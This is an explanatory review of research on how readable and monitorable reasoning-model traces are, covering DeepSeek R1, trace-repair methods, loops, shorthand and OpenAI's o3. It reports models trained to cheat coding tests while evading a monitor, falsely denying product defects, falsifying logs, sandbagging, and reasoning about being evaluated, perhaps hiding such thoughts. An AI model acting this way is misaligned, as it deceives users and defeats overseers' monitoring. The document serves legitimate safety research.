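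DeepSeek doesn't report how often these problems occurred, so it isn't clear whether the traces got worse during the first stage or were untidy from the start. Some of the discarded text may also have been clear, since a long paragraph or a block of code isn't necessarily hard to follow.

Little in the first stage of training held the model to its cold-start style. DeepSeek used the same weak KL penalty and moving reference model as for R1-Zero, and set the clipping limit at 10 rather than the more usual 0.2. The language reward, however, applied at every step, so the share of words in the target language should hold for as long as the reward stays in place. The reward would not protect grammar or word meanings in the same way.

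For the second round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek also went back to the original base model instead of continuing from the one it had just trained. Any odd habits from the first stage could therefore reach the final R1 only through text that had passed the filters. The reinforcement learning that followed lasted 1,700 steps, about a sixth as many as R1-Zero's 10,400, so R1 can't show whether reasoning that starts out readable would stay readable over a run as long as R1-Zero's.

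A language reward doesn't entirely remove language mixing in later models either. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a language-consistency reward and a length penalty, but Chinese words that fit the context, such as 至少 ("at least"), still occasionally appear in its English traces. V3.2 also drops verbs and spaces. A length penalty might encourage this, and a language reward would do little to prevent it.

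### Repair after training

Developers can also try to improve traces after the main training is over. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do this with a reward for traces that are informative about the model's own output. It uses no correct answers and no monitor. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same question, and the reward for each trace is:

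reward = [ln(probability of the output after its own trace) − ln(average probability of that output after all the traces)] ÷ output length

Suppose a model writes four traces, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after the trace that led to it and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward for that trace is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.1. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because the trace would add no information about the answer beyond what the question provided. The method caps the highest rewards in each group so that training concentrates on the less informative traces.

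A model could earn this reward with a code, for example by starting a trace with "blue" whenever it was about to choose B. To discourage this, the researchers penalize the model if the outputs that follow a given trace differ from those it would have produced before repair. If "blue" did not already lead to B, the model would be penalized for making it do so.

They tested the method on three models whose traces they had deliberately degraded:

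| Model and damage | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained to write shorter traces | Combined legibility and coverage, out of 4 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to cheat on coding tests and evade a monitor | Cheating that a monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on documents that led it to hide product defects | False denials that a monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

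The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B with reinforcement learning for 200 steps, rewarding correct answers and penalizing long ones. The length penalty applied only when every attempt at a question was correct. On GPQA Diamond, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 steps and to 3.48 after 200. Because of the length penalty, this decline is a poor guide to training that rewards only correct answers.

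Repair recovered 56% of the loss on GPQA Diamond while keeping 80% of the token savings. On AIME problems it recovered only 24%, although Anwar and colleagues describe the recovery across their three models as "most or all". Part of the gain may come from longer traces, since the median GPQA trace grew from 261 to 384 tokens. The original model's median was 881.

The Qwen model had learned to cheat by writing code that passed the tests it could see but failed the others. After repair, its cheating rate fell from 86% to 27%, and the share of its programs that passed every test rose from 11% to 49%. The monitor's false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty on changed outputs, the monitor caught more of the cheating (54.5%), but its false alarm rate reached 20.1%.

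To see what repair had changed, the researchers gave the repaired model's traces to the unrepaired model and had it write the code. The unrepaired model solved 47.6% of the tasks this way, compared with 12.0% when it used its own traces and 48.2% when the repaired model wrote the code. Repair had therefore mostly taught the model to reason its way to honest solutions, and had done less to make it admit to cheating.

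**Concealed defects.** In the third experiment, GPT-OSS-120B acted as a customer-support agent with access to internal engineering reports. It falsely denied known defects 56% of the time before repair and 25% after. The monitor caught a larger share of the remaining denials at every check over 700 steps. The denial rate fell to a low of 14% at step 500 and then rose, though the average at step 700 is uncertain because the runs differed widely.

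### Whether the wording recovered

Repair improved monitorability for cheating and concealment, but the concealment traces were already readable. One example is in ordinary English both before and after repair. The unrepaired trace mentions an internal report of a privacy leak and the lack of a public advisory, then ends with a decision to answer "no". The repaired trace cites the same report, and the model answers "yes".

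Only the experiment with shortened traces scored legibility. Anwar and colleagues report coverage and the combined score, but not legibility separately. Each trace's combined score is the square root of legibility times coverage, so average legibility must be at least the square of the average combined score divided by average coverage. On GPQA Diamond, average legibility was at least 3.92 out of 4 before shortening, 3.74 after it and 3.88 after repair. Shortening lowered legibility by at most 0.26 points, compared with about 0.44 for coverage. The shorter traces had mainly lost steps. Repair restored about half of the lost coverage and may also have reversed some of any small loss in legibility.

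The method may not help a model whose words have already changed meaning. It penalizes departures from the model as it was just before repair, so if "checked" already means "skipped" in that model's traces, the penalty tends to preserve the new meaning. The reward would not discourage this either, because such a trace can still predict the output. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by Anwar and colleagues, shows that information about the output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, since a monitor may be unable to extract it.

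Longer repair can also make traces unwieldy. When the researchers trained the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on ethical questions, its traces grew from an average of 33 sentences to 61 after 50 steps and 109 after 100. After seeing this growth, they chose to report the model from step 50. They also leave open whether the gains would survive further training, which matters to developers planning another round of reinforcement learning.

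*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three other ways to raise monitorability: fine-tuning a model on its own outputs, rewarding it through a monitor, and training it by self-distillation on fresh samples. Scores generally improved, but by varying amounts, and the paper's two measures sometimes gave conflicting results on individual tasks. Fine-tuning traces late in development can backfire, as it seems to have done with OpenAI's o3, whose traces became more repetitive.

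The clearest recovery in wording is still the one from R1-Zero to R1. DeepSeek achieved it by retraining from the base model on filtered and rewritten text. Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of R1's training took another 41,000. Together, that is less than half of the 101,000 GPU-hours used to train R1-Zero.

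## Whether unreadable text gathers late in long traces

Outcome training often makes reasoning traces longer, as it did for R1-Zero. If the later parts of a trace are harder to follow, the extra length alone can make a model's writing look worse. Suppose 1% of the text is unreadable in the first 4,000 tokens of a trace and 10% after that. If all of a model's traces stop at 4,000 tokens, its average is 1%. If training lengthens them to 16,000, the average becomes

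(4,000 × 1% + 12,000 × 10%) ÷ 16,000 = 7.75%

although the text at any given position is no harder to read than before. A developer who plotted only the average would see it rise almost eightfold and might conclude that the wording had drifted.

Making traces longer raises the average share of unreadable text only if the text gets worse with distance from the start. If the last quarter of every trace is 10% unreadable and the rest is 1%, the average is 3.25% whatever the trace's length. Length also can't explain a change in wording when traces stay about the same length, as they did in OpenAI's o3 run.

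Theory gives some reason to expect traces to grow longer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simplified model of reasoning, no finite average length is optimal when the reward ignores length. In practice, token limits and length penalties stop the growth.

### Shorthand

1a3orn gave DeepSeek V3.2 puzzles about the order of events named after animals and looked at how its writing changed within a trace. The model mostly wrote full sentences at first and clipped ones later, leaving out verbs and spaces. As the trace went on, forms of "to be" became rarer at any sampling temperature, and more punctuation marks had no space after them.

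These measures are crude, as 1a3orn acknowledges, and some of the change may come from the task. A trace tends to start by restating the puzzle, which takes sentences, and later works through possible orders, which can be done in lists. A list like "1,2,3,4" has no verb or spaces but is easy to read. A fairer test would compare the same kind of step, such as applying a single clue, early and late in the trace.

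DeepSeek penalized length when it trained V3.2, so the shorthand might be a way to save tokens. 1a3orn checked this with a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. V3.2 had abbreviated the animals' names, but "Dg" and "Fs" take two tokens each, while "Dog" and "Fish" take one. "Ct" and "Bd" take one token each, the same as the full words. When 1a3orn spelled out the abbreviations in a 92-token passage, it shrank to 89 tokens. The check doesn't cover the missing verbs, though, and leaving out "is" does save a token, so the length penalty could still explain the clipped grammar.

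1a3orn thinks the model is imitating the notes people write when they work quickly. One piece of evidence is a spelling mistake in a model's trace, 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("don't know either"). The final characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced dào, so a person typing Chinese by sound could easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the mistake from human text. But people's private notes can be hard for others to follow, and an imitation of them may be too.

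A terse style may also reinforce itself, because a model reads its own earlier text as it writes. Hristov (2026), in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, tested this on six combinations of open model and hosting service. Partway through a task, another model condensed the open model's earlier reasoning. The open model then continued from either the original or the condensed version, with no instruction to be brief. Later reasoning was shorter after the condensed version in 151 of 172 comparisons, and the number of successful runs barely changed (166 of 174, against 165). In the two models Hristov examined turn by turn, the reduction grew from 9% on the first turn to 56% on the third.

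Paraphrases of about the original length produced no consistent shortening, which suggests the condensing mattered. It isn't clear exactly what the models responded to, because condensing also removed repetition and may have removed doubts. The experiment counted tokens and did not score readability, but it shows how a few clipped sentences could lead to more of them without further training.

### Loops

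A model can also get stuck repeating itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. With sampling randomness turned off, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest competition problems and 13% to the easiest. The researchers also found that a model assigns a higher probability to continuing a repetition the longer it goes on.

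Loops would be more common late in traces even if the chance of entering one stayed constant, because models rarely get out of them. If each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a permanent loop, about 4% of traces will be looping at token 4,000 and 15% at token 16,000.

*Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) measured how persistent loops are. It marked a passage as repetitive if it meant nearly the same thing as an earlier one, and treated the first unbroken run of such passages as the start of a loop. When a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model answered graduate science questions without sampling randomness, 13% of passages were repetitive before the loop started and 96% were afterward. At a more typical temperature of 0.6, the figures were 2% and 43%, so the model escaped loops more often. The method itself produces some of the contrast, because a loop by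 definition starts with repetitive passages and later passages have more earlier text to match.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to start looping when they can't solve a problem but keep trying. Before repeating whole sentences, a model often makes the same point several times in different words. A test that counts repeated wording will therefore place the start of a loop too late.

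Duan and colleagues tested open reasoning models on 700 problems designed to provoke loops. The models repeated whole statements in 4% to 45% of responses, compared with less than 3% for base models and models trained only to follow instructions. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning causes loops, because several of the worst models had learned to reason by imitating another model's traces. Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses without sampling randomness, but QwQ-32B, the model it had learned from, looped in only 4%. They attribute much of the looping to imperfect imitation.

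### Nonsense and mixed languages on hard questions

Reading the earlier text can help explain loops or shorthand, but not nonsense. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters in their traces, then gave perfectly coherent final answers. It also reports more illegible text on harder questions.

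Harder questions usually get longer traces, so an effect of difficulty can look like an effect of position. Researchers could separate the two by comparing readability at the same positions, such as tokens 2,000 to 3,000, in traces on easy and hard questions.

The R1 results have another problem, which also affects how that paper ranks models. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* reports a rerun of the R1 test on a different hosting service. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28, and no trace scored above 5, whereas at least a fifth had scored 7 or more on the original service. Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the original results. A fault that occasionally makes a model produce nonsense is more likely to do so in a long trace, so it could also explain why illegibility rose with difficulty.

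The rerun's write-up describes R1's traces on these science questions as readable throughout, even when they are long. It describes o3's traces as odd but legible at first and soon much worse. These descriptions directly address where unreadable text appears, but they are one reader's impressions, not measurements.

The figures for language mixing are firmer. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave QwQ-32B-Preview 500 mathematics problems in Chinese, and 77% of its responses mixed in English. Longer responses switched language slightly more often per token and contained a larger share of English. Sometimes the model switched fully to English after getting stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also found more mixing on harder tasks, while final answers stayed closer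 to the language of the question.

Li and colleagues also found that language mixing in one open model, Tina-Open-RS1, increased with the number of reinforcement learning steps. Mixed-language attempts scored better than single-language attempts at the same question, so GRPO reinforced them. This is a plausible way for training to change the wording itself. Measuring mixing by position at each checkpoint would show whether it had become more common throughout the trace or whether the model was writing more of the late text, where mixing is most common.

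### Whether late passages help the answer

Much of the text late in a trace seems to make little difference to the answer, at least in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues took 1,880 traces that led to correct answers, cut each one after every step, and made the model answer immediately at each cut. On average, 61% to 93% of the steps came after the model could first answer correctly, depending on the model and benchmark. For the hardest problems, the range was 46% to 85%.

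Those figures probably overstate how much text is redundant, because the method stops at the first correct answer even if the model would have given a different answer a few steps later. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step alone was enough to produce the correct answer for at least half of the traces, so the models may have been able to solve many of these problems without a trace. When a different model, GPT-4o-mini, answered from the shortened traces, only 31% to 60% of the steps were unnecessary.

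*Concise-9B* (2026) uses a stricter test. Every 2,048 tokens, it checks what answer the model would give, and it counts the answer as settled only when every later check agrees with the final answer. By this measure too, models often settle on an answer long before they state it as their conclusion. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), dropping the last segment of each trace saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%.

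These experiments tested late text in general, and unreadable text may behave differently. When Jose cut traces off at a legibility threshold, accuracy fell by 53%. But this also removed any readable reasoning after the cutoff, so the drop doesn't show that the illegible text helped the model answer correctly.

In the original R1 data, 42 of the 60 most illegible traces ended in wrong answers. On the questions where R1's traces were least legible, it was wrong 78% of the time on the original service and 48% on the other service. Jose replied that illegible reasoning might still be better than none, even if clear reasoning would be better still. Both claims could be true, because one compares illegible text with stopping early and the other compares it with a readable trace.

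The evidence is clearer for loops. When Xie and colleagues cut traces off where a loop began, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 90.8% to 83.2%. Accuracy recovered to 89.6% when they gave the model a short prompt and room to finish, so the repetition itself had helped little.

If some nonsense is filler that breaks up repetitive reasoning, 1a3orn expects it to appear in large blocks and to be less common in models that can use tools, since tool calls also interrupt the repetition. Data on where these blocks occur could also help test the idea, because they should tend to follow repetitive passages.

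### Plotting readability by position

To tell whether average readability falls because traces get longer or because their wording gets worse, researchers can divide the traces from each checkpoint into windows of, say, 1,000 tokens. A judge scores the windows in random order, without knowing which checkpoint they came from. The judge should also see the text before each window, because a reader who has seen the model shorten "Dog" to "Dg" can follow the abbreviation later. Plotting the share of unreadable windows against distance from the start of the trace gives one curve per checkpoint. If the curves overlap, longer traces explain the worse average. If a later checkpoint's curve is higher, its wording has become less readable at the same distance from the start.

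The table extends the opening example. At the early checkpoint, nearly all traces stop at 4,000 tokens, but a few run to 16,000 and show what the model's text looks like late in a long trace. At the later checkpoint, every trace is 16,000 tokens long.

| | Early checkpoint | Later, with only length changed | Later, with worse wording too |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 tokens | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Next 12,000 tokens | 10% | 10% | 14% |
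| Average over all text | about 1% | 7.75% | 11.25% |

In the last column, the average rises by about 10 points. Applying the early checkpoint's rates to the later checkpoint's lengths gives 7.75%, so length accounts for nearly 7 points of the increase and wording for 3.5. This split depends on the early checkpoint's few long traces, which are the only evidence of its rates after token 4,000.

The mix of questions can distort the late part of a curve, much as it distorts scores that count only correct answers. An early checkpoint might reach token 12,000 only on the hardest tenth of the questions, and a later one on half of them. The later checkpoint's text past that point would then look clearer than it should, because its sample includes easier questions. To avoid this, researchers can compare checkpoints in each window using only the questions where both reached it, and report how many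 traces remain.

A second plot against distance from the end of the trace would show whether unreadable text appears after a certain number of tokens or just before the model finishes. Shorthand, loops and nonsense need separate curves, since a fall in one could hide a rise in another.

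## Comparing finished models by size and family

Scoring traces at many checkpoints requires access to a training run. Most researchers have only finished models, so most published evidence on readability compares those. Such comparisons can show that unreadable traces exist, and a single model with clear traces after heavy outcome training refutes the claim that such training always makes traces unreadable. But these comparisons can't show how much of a difference in readability comes from the amount of training, because finished models usually differ in size, starting data and training.

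Adding more models to the comparison provides less evidence when the models are related. Five distilled versions of R1, for example, are closer to one independent observation than to five, because they learned to reason by imitating R1's traces and may have copied any odd habits they show.

### Jose's scores

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* makes the broadest comparison of this kind, covering 14 models. To test R1, Jose took the first 100 questions of the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and made them harder by removing the answer choices. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o graded the traces for illegibility, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read.

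| Model | Average illegibility |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 4.59 |
| R1 | 4.30 |
| QwQ | 3.78 |
| R1's distilled versions | about 3.3 |

Claude models were notably more legible, and researchers still debate why. R1's scores varied widely (standard deviation 2.13), and 29.4% of its traces scored above 7. One trace about organic chemistry contains the string "takeoffwhetherdenumg products". Jose also found that larger models tended to write less legibly than smaller ones trained the same way.

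### Whether the illegible text was useful

Two of Jose's experiments seem to conflict on whether illegible text helps a model. In the truncation test, cutting traces off at a legibility threshold lowered accuracy by 53%. In the other, Jose sampled 100 attempts at each of 100 questions. Attempts with more legible traces were hardly more likely to be correct overall, though accuracy rose with legibility on some questions and fell on others.

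The results are compatible because the first experiment removes reasoning, while the second compares complete attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60 of 100 attempts whether it writes clearly or not, because it does the same calculation either way. Legibility and accuracy are then unrelated. If the model has to stop halfway through the calculation, it might succeed only 28 times, a fall of 53%, so the garbled text would still help, as much as clear text would.

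Even if the garbled text were useless, accuracy could fall because the cut also removes any readable reasoning after it. Cutting clear traces for the same questions at the same positions would test this. If accuracy fell just as far, stopping early would explain the 53% drop.

The differences between individual questions are weak evidence too. In 100 separate tests at the usual 5% threshold, about five would show a relationship by chance.

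Most of R1's least legible traces ended in wrong answers, but hard questions could cause both the garbled writing and the errors. Comparing attempts at the same question removes the effect of difficulty.

### The challenge to the R1 result

The R1 scores surprised nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous researcher who had used the model extensively and found its traces fluent. nostalgebraist suspected that the company hosting the model was responsible for the scores. 1a3orn had read hundreds of traces from open models, including DeepSeek's, and found shorthand but no random text.

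When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can run it on their own systems. The software developer Simon Willison notes that most AI laboratories leave format conversions and quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) to these companies and to volunteers, and that much can go wrong. According to nostalgebraist, a badly configured copy of R1 sometimes writes strings of unrelated words.

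Jose first replied that the hosts returning readable traces were labelled as running a quantized R1, which would mean the readable traces came from damaged copies of the model. But the configuration file for Jose's experiment specified an 8-bit version from the host Targon, and Novita, the host nostalgebraist chose for a rerun, also used 8 bits.

For *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran Jose's code on Novita and compared both readability and accuracy. A first attempt also used Microsoft's Azure service, but many of the Azure responses had no final answer, so nostalgebraist repeated the test without Azure.

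| | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Standard deviation | 2.13 | 0.76 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

If Novita's copy were the damaged one, it should have done worse on the questions, but it gave fewer wrong answers. With about 300 traces from each host, that difference is roughly three standard errors. Novita's copy also gave more fully correct answers, but that difference is only about one standard error, so chance could explain it.

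The gap looks larger on the questions where Targon's traces were least legible. Selecting those questions probably exaggerates it, though, because a second run on Targon might also have produced more legible traces for them.

Jose conceded that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims, and said the right check would have been to test the model's abilities on each host instead of relying on the labels. Others had also told Jose that the judge scored some legible but difficult text too high. The rerun contains likely examples. Its three worst traces scored 5, and the judge's complaints included repetition and complex chemical notation.

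Emmons and colleagues provide separate evidence that R1 is readable. On hard questions that it answered correctly, R1 scored 99.2% for legibility with one judge and 97.8% with another. The main judge gave no trace from any of their five models a score below 2 out of 4. The study left out wrong answers, but that doesn't seem to explain the contrast with Jose's results. In the Targon data, 18 of the 60 least legible traces led to answers that were at least partially correct, and these 18 made up about one in ten of all such answers. If R1 normally wrote that way, Emmons and colleagues should have found some very low scores.

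The hosting explanation fits less neatly with the final answers, which the abstract of Jose's paper describes as perfectly coherent. According to nostalgebraist, a faulty setup can garble answers as well as traces. The answers may have stayed coherent because they are shorter. If the fault occurs at random, an answer a thirtieth as long as the trace would contain, on average, only a thirtieth as many garbled passages.

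### What remains disputed

Faulty hosting may not explain QwQ's score. Jose thinks the results for Qwen models depend less on the host, but isn't confident about that, and nostalgebraist had little experience with QwQ.

Another researcher also had trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes those attempts and the limits of using language models as judges. Scores varied between judges, and some judges seemed to penalize Chinese words even when they made sense in context. The same researcher had QwQ answer from complete traces. QwQ was right more often after the less legible traces, but the advantage disappeared when the researcher adjusted for length. Longer traces may have contained more work.

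The paper's original conclusions still influence newer research. In October 2026, six months after the rerun, Sullivan and Koller cited the fall in accuracy without mentioning the hosting problem. Jose still considers the truncation result interesting and thinks other evidence supports the wider case for drift.

It is also unclear why R1 scored almost as badly as R1-Zero. Given DeepSeek's efforts to make R1 readable, the gap should have been much larger than 0.29 points. If R1-Zero's scores came from as many traces and varied as much as R1's, this gap is less than two standard errors, so the test may not have distinguished the models.

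A hosting fault could have hidden a real difference between the models by adding garbled text to both models' traces. R1's score on Novita is 2.3 points better than R1-Zero's original score, but the scores come from different hosts as well as different models. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of R1-Zero on a host known to work properly.

R1-Zero may also be more readable than its reputation suggests. Li and colleagues found that it switched languages in 10.9% of its responses to Chinese mathematics problems, compared with 27.1% for R1. They suggest that this unexpected result may come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. R1-Zero did worse on another measure, the share of text in the wrong language (0.82% against 0.38%), because it stayed in the other language for longer when it switched.

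### Larger and smaller models

The rerun also weakens Jose's finding that larger models write less legibly. R1 is far larger than any of its distilled versions, and it originally scored about a point worse than they did. With the rerun's score of 2.28, it would be about a point better than them. The distilled models might also improve on another host, so the rerun doesn't show that larger models write more legibly.

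The best remaining evidence for a size effect comes from Roytburg and colleagues, who compared 12 models, including three same-family pairs: GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion. In each pair, weaker models made less use of the larger model's traces than of the smaller model's. But the larger model ranked only one or two places lower, and if size had no effect, it would still rank lower in all three pairs one time in eight.

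A weak monitor also had more difficulty evaluating traces from the larger GPT-OSS model. The monitor checked traces on mathematics problems that most of the models had failed, judging whether each was correct. Its F1 score, which combines the share of wrong traces it caught with the share of the traces it flagged that were actually wrong, was 0.63 for the smaller model and 0.47 for the larger. But a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot even in clear prose, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the larger model's traces are less readable.

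Emmons and colleagues found almost no difference in legibility between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (99.8%) and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash (99.9%). Pro, the more capable model, had higher coverage (99.4% versus 97.9%), meaning it left out fewer steps. One would expect the opposite if stronger models simply needed to write less down.

Li and colleagues' results on language mixing allow a comparison of training methods at a single size, because five of the six models below have 32 billion parameters.

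| Model | Training after pretraining | Chinese problems with mixed-language responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Outcome-based reinforcement learning (later version) | 29.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of R1 | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation of R1 | 23.6% |

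The rate of language mixing varies almost ninefold among the 32-billion-parameter models. One of the two distilled models is four times the size of the other, but their rates differ by only 2.4 percentage points. They also started from different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate size, but it gives no sign that size has a large effect.

The two QwQ releases are the same size but differ considerably in how consistently their traces stay in one language. Li and colleagues suspect that the developers added a language constraint to the later version. Someone who tested only these two models, without knowing how they were trained, might conclude that further reinforcement learning makes traces more consistent. All six models almost never mixed languages on English problems, so an English-only test would have shown little difference between them.

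### Why size and training change together

No published study appears to train models of several sizes with one recipe and measure how readable their traces become. OpenAI has compared models with different amounts of pretraining, but it measured monitorability rather than readability. Comparing finished models is a poor substitute because developers build models of different sizes differently, so differences in readability may have causes other than size.

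Models in the same family can differ in training method as well as size, partly because reinforcement learning on a large model is expensive and training smaller models on its traces is cheaper. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, then trained smaller models only to imitate its traces. Any difference between R1 and the smaller models could therefore come from size or training method, and testing them on more questions would not separate the two.

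Models also differ in their starting data. Developers often train a new model on traces from an earlier one before its own reinforcement learning begins. A larger model's traces may therefore be clearer because the developer selected cleaner examples, or stranger because the earlier model's traces were already strange.

Models of different sizes would not receive the same training even with identical data and the same number of steps. Suppose a small model solves a hard question in 1% of attempts and a large one in 20%. With 16 attempts per question, the small model has about a 15% chance of at least one success to learn from, and the large model about a 97% chance. The large model therefore gets far more reinforcement from the same questions. Developers can compensate by giving the large model harder questions, but then the two models train on different data.

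This could make reasoning traces either more or less readable. More reinforcement gives a large model more chances to pick up odd wording. But if Sullivan and Koller are right that drift comes from learning unfamiliar tasks, a large model should drift less on questions it can already answer.

A study of size would therefore need several checkpoints from each of several models of different sizes, all in one family and none trained to imitate a larger model's traces. Researchers could then compare the models at equal numbers of sampled tokens and again at equal accuracy. If the larger model's traces were harder to read only in the first comparison, the difference would more likely be due to how much the model had learned than to its size.

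## What frontier laboratories have measured during training

Frontier laboratories have training checkpoints that outsiders lack, but they have published few measurements from them. The most detailed series of measurements covers OpenAI's o3 and records what the model reasoned about and some changes in its vocabulary. Other series measure how well a monitor could predict a model's behaviour, or how well a model could restyle its trace when told to. None of these series scores readability from one checkpoint to the next.

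### o3's reasoning about oversight

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, covers part of the reinforcement learning used to build o3's capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers ran alignment tests on successive checkpoints, many of which give the model a chance to deceive someone or break rules. Another model then searched the traces for metagaming, which means reasoning about feedback or oversight that exists outside the task's scenario. In a test called Log Falsification, the model has recorded readings above a required limit and is under pressure to fake them. Reasoning about how a grading program would score the log counts as metagaming.

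The share of alignment-test samples in which the model said it might be in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this stage of training included no alignment tests. On hard engineering tasks, the share of samples with such statements stayed at zero, but metagaming in general became more common there too. OpenAI has seen similar increases in more recent training runs.

In Log Falsification, metagaming appeared in a steadily growing share of samples while the number of reasoning tokens stayed about the same, so longer traces don't explain the rise. The incentives in the test also mattered. The model reasoned more about being evaluated as training went on when the researchers told it that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, but they found no significant increase when they told it that a score below the threshold would block it.

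These percentages measure how often a subject comes up, not how clearly the model writes about it. The total includes clear sentences, such as "This looks like a test of alignment", which the released o3 occasionally wrote, as well as garbled ones that the grading model can make out. If anything, the high figures late in training suggest that another model could still follow much of the text.

### Familiar words with new uses

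The study's findings on vocabulary relate more directly to readability. At early checkpoints, o3 rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and a growing share of those uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as a presumed grader. The researchers describe this as a change in the words' meaning. They needed extensive manual review to find these words. A comparison with word frequencies in ordinary web text instead identifies words that o3 uses more disproportionately, such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows".

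This is the best published evidence of semantic drift inside a frontier training run, but a change of subject could account for part of it. Because o3 came to write about oversight more, "scoreboard" would refer to oversight more often even if the model had always been inclined to use the word that way. Similarly, "bank" means a riverside more often in a book about fishing than in one about finance. A stricter test would ask people what each term refers to only in passages about oversight, from early and late checkpoints, though early passages of that kind would be scarce.

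In the five tests that the study examines most closely, o3 also used the name "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an AI safety organization, but o3 used its name loosely, in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. A reader who took the name literally would conclude that o3 thought Redwood had written the test. METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 used the name in a similar way. The study breaks down o3's use of the name by test, not by checkpoint, so it doesn't show whether that use grew during training.

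The study's excerpts all come from late in capability training and are rough but mostly intelligible. One expresses concern that the model's overseers "can inspect vantage of conversation" and will see that the model ran code. Without matching excerpts from early checkpoints, it isn't clear whether the traces became rougher during training.

The researchers had more trouble with the reasoning as a whole, and report that they couldn't tell directly from the traces why the model took misaligned actions. One of them later explained that the traces wander through so many possibilities, in the model's own vocabulary, that several incompatible explanations of its actions fit the same trace. As with repetition, a judge that sees only short passages could easily miss the problem.

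### Before and after safety training

The study also compares the last checkpoint from this stage with the released o3, which had gone through safety training. One of the tests below gives the model an impossible programming task to see whether it falsely claims to have finished. Another gives the model a reason to sandbag, or deliberately score badly.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
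|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

In Log Falsification, both the metagaming and the misconduct almost disappeared. The model may have learned to behave honestly for the intended reasons, or to leave its thoughts about oversight out of the trace. OpenAI was still working on ways to distinguish between these two explanations.

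The released o3 is known for bursts of repetitive nonsense like "disclaim disclaim illusions". One of the researchers at first blamed capability training, but changed their mind after seeing that extreme repetition was relatively infrequent in checkpoints from before safety training. This repetition, the most conspicuous unreadable text in o3, therefore seems to have become common mainly after the long outcome-based training that people tend to blame for it.

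That is one researcher's reading of the traces, and no published count supports it. The timing also doesn't prove that safety training caused the nonsense, as the researcher acknowledges. A fault that began during reinforcement learning might only have become obvious later. OpenAI could at least settle the timing by giving both checkpoints the same prompts and counting the repetitions. Until then, o3's nonsense is poor evidence of how outcome rewards affect a trace.

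### Monitorability in two large runs

OpenAI's December 2025 study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, measured monitorability during two frontier reinforcement learning runs, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations change the prompt, for example by adding a hint. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, which experts have listed, and the monitor must identify which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor must predict a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The basic score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. Xiong and colleagues' score uses the same two shares.

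If a monitor flags 80% of the programs that cheat and clears 90% of those that don't, the score is 0.72. A monitor that flags every program scores 0, and one that flags half of them at random scores about 0.25.

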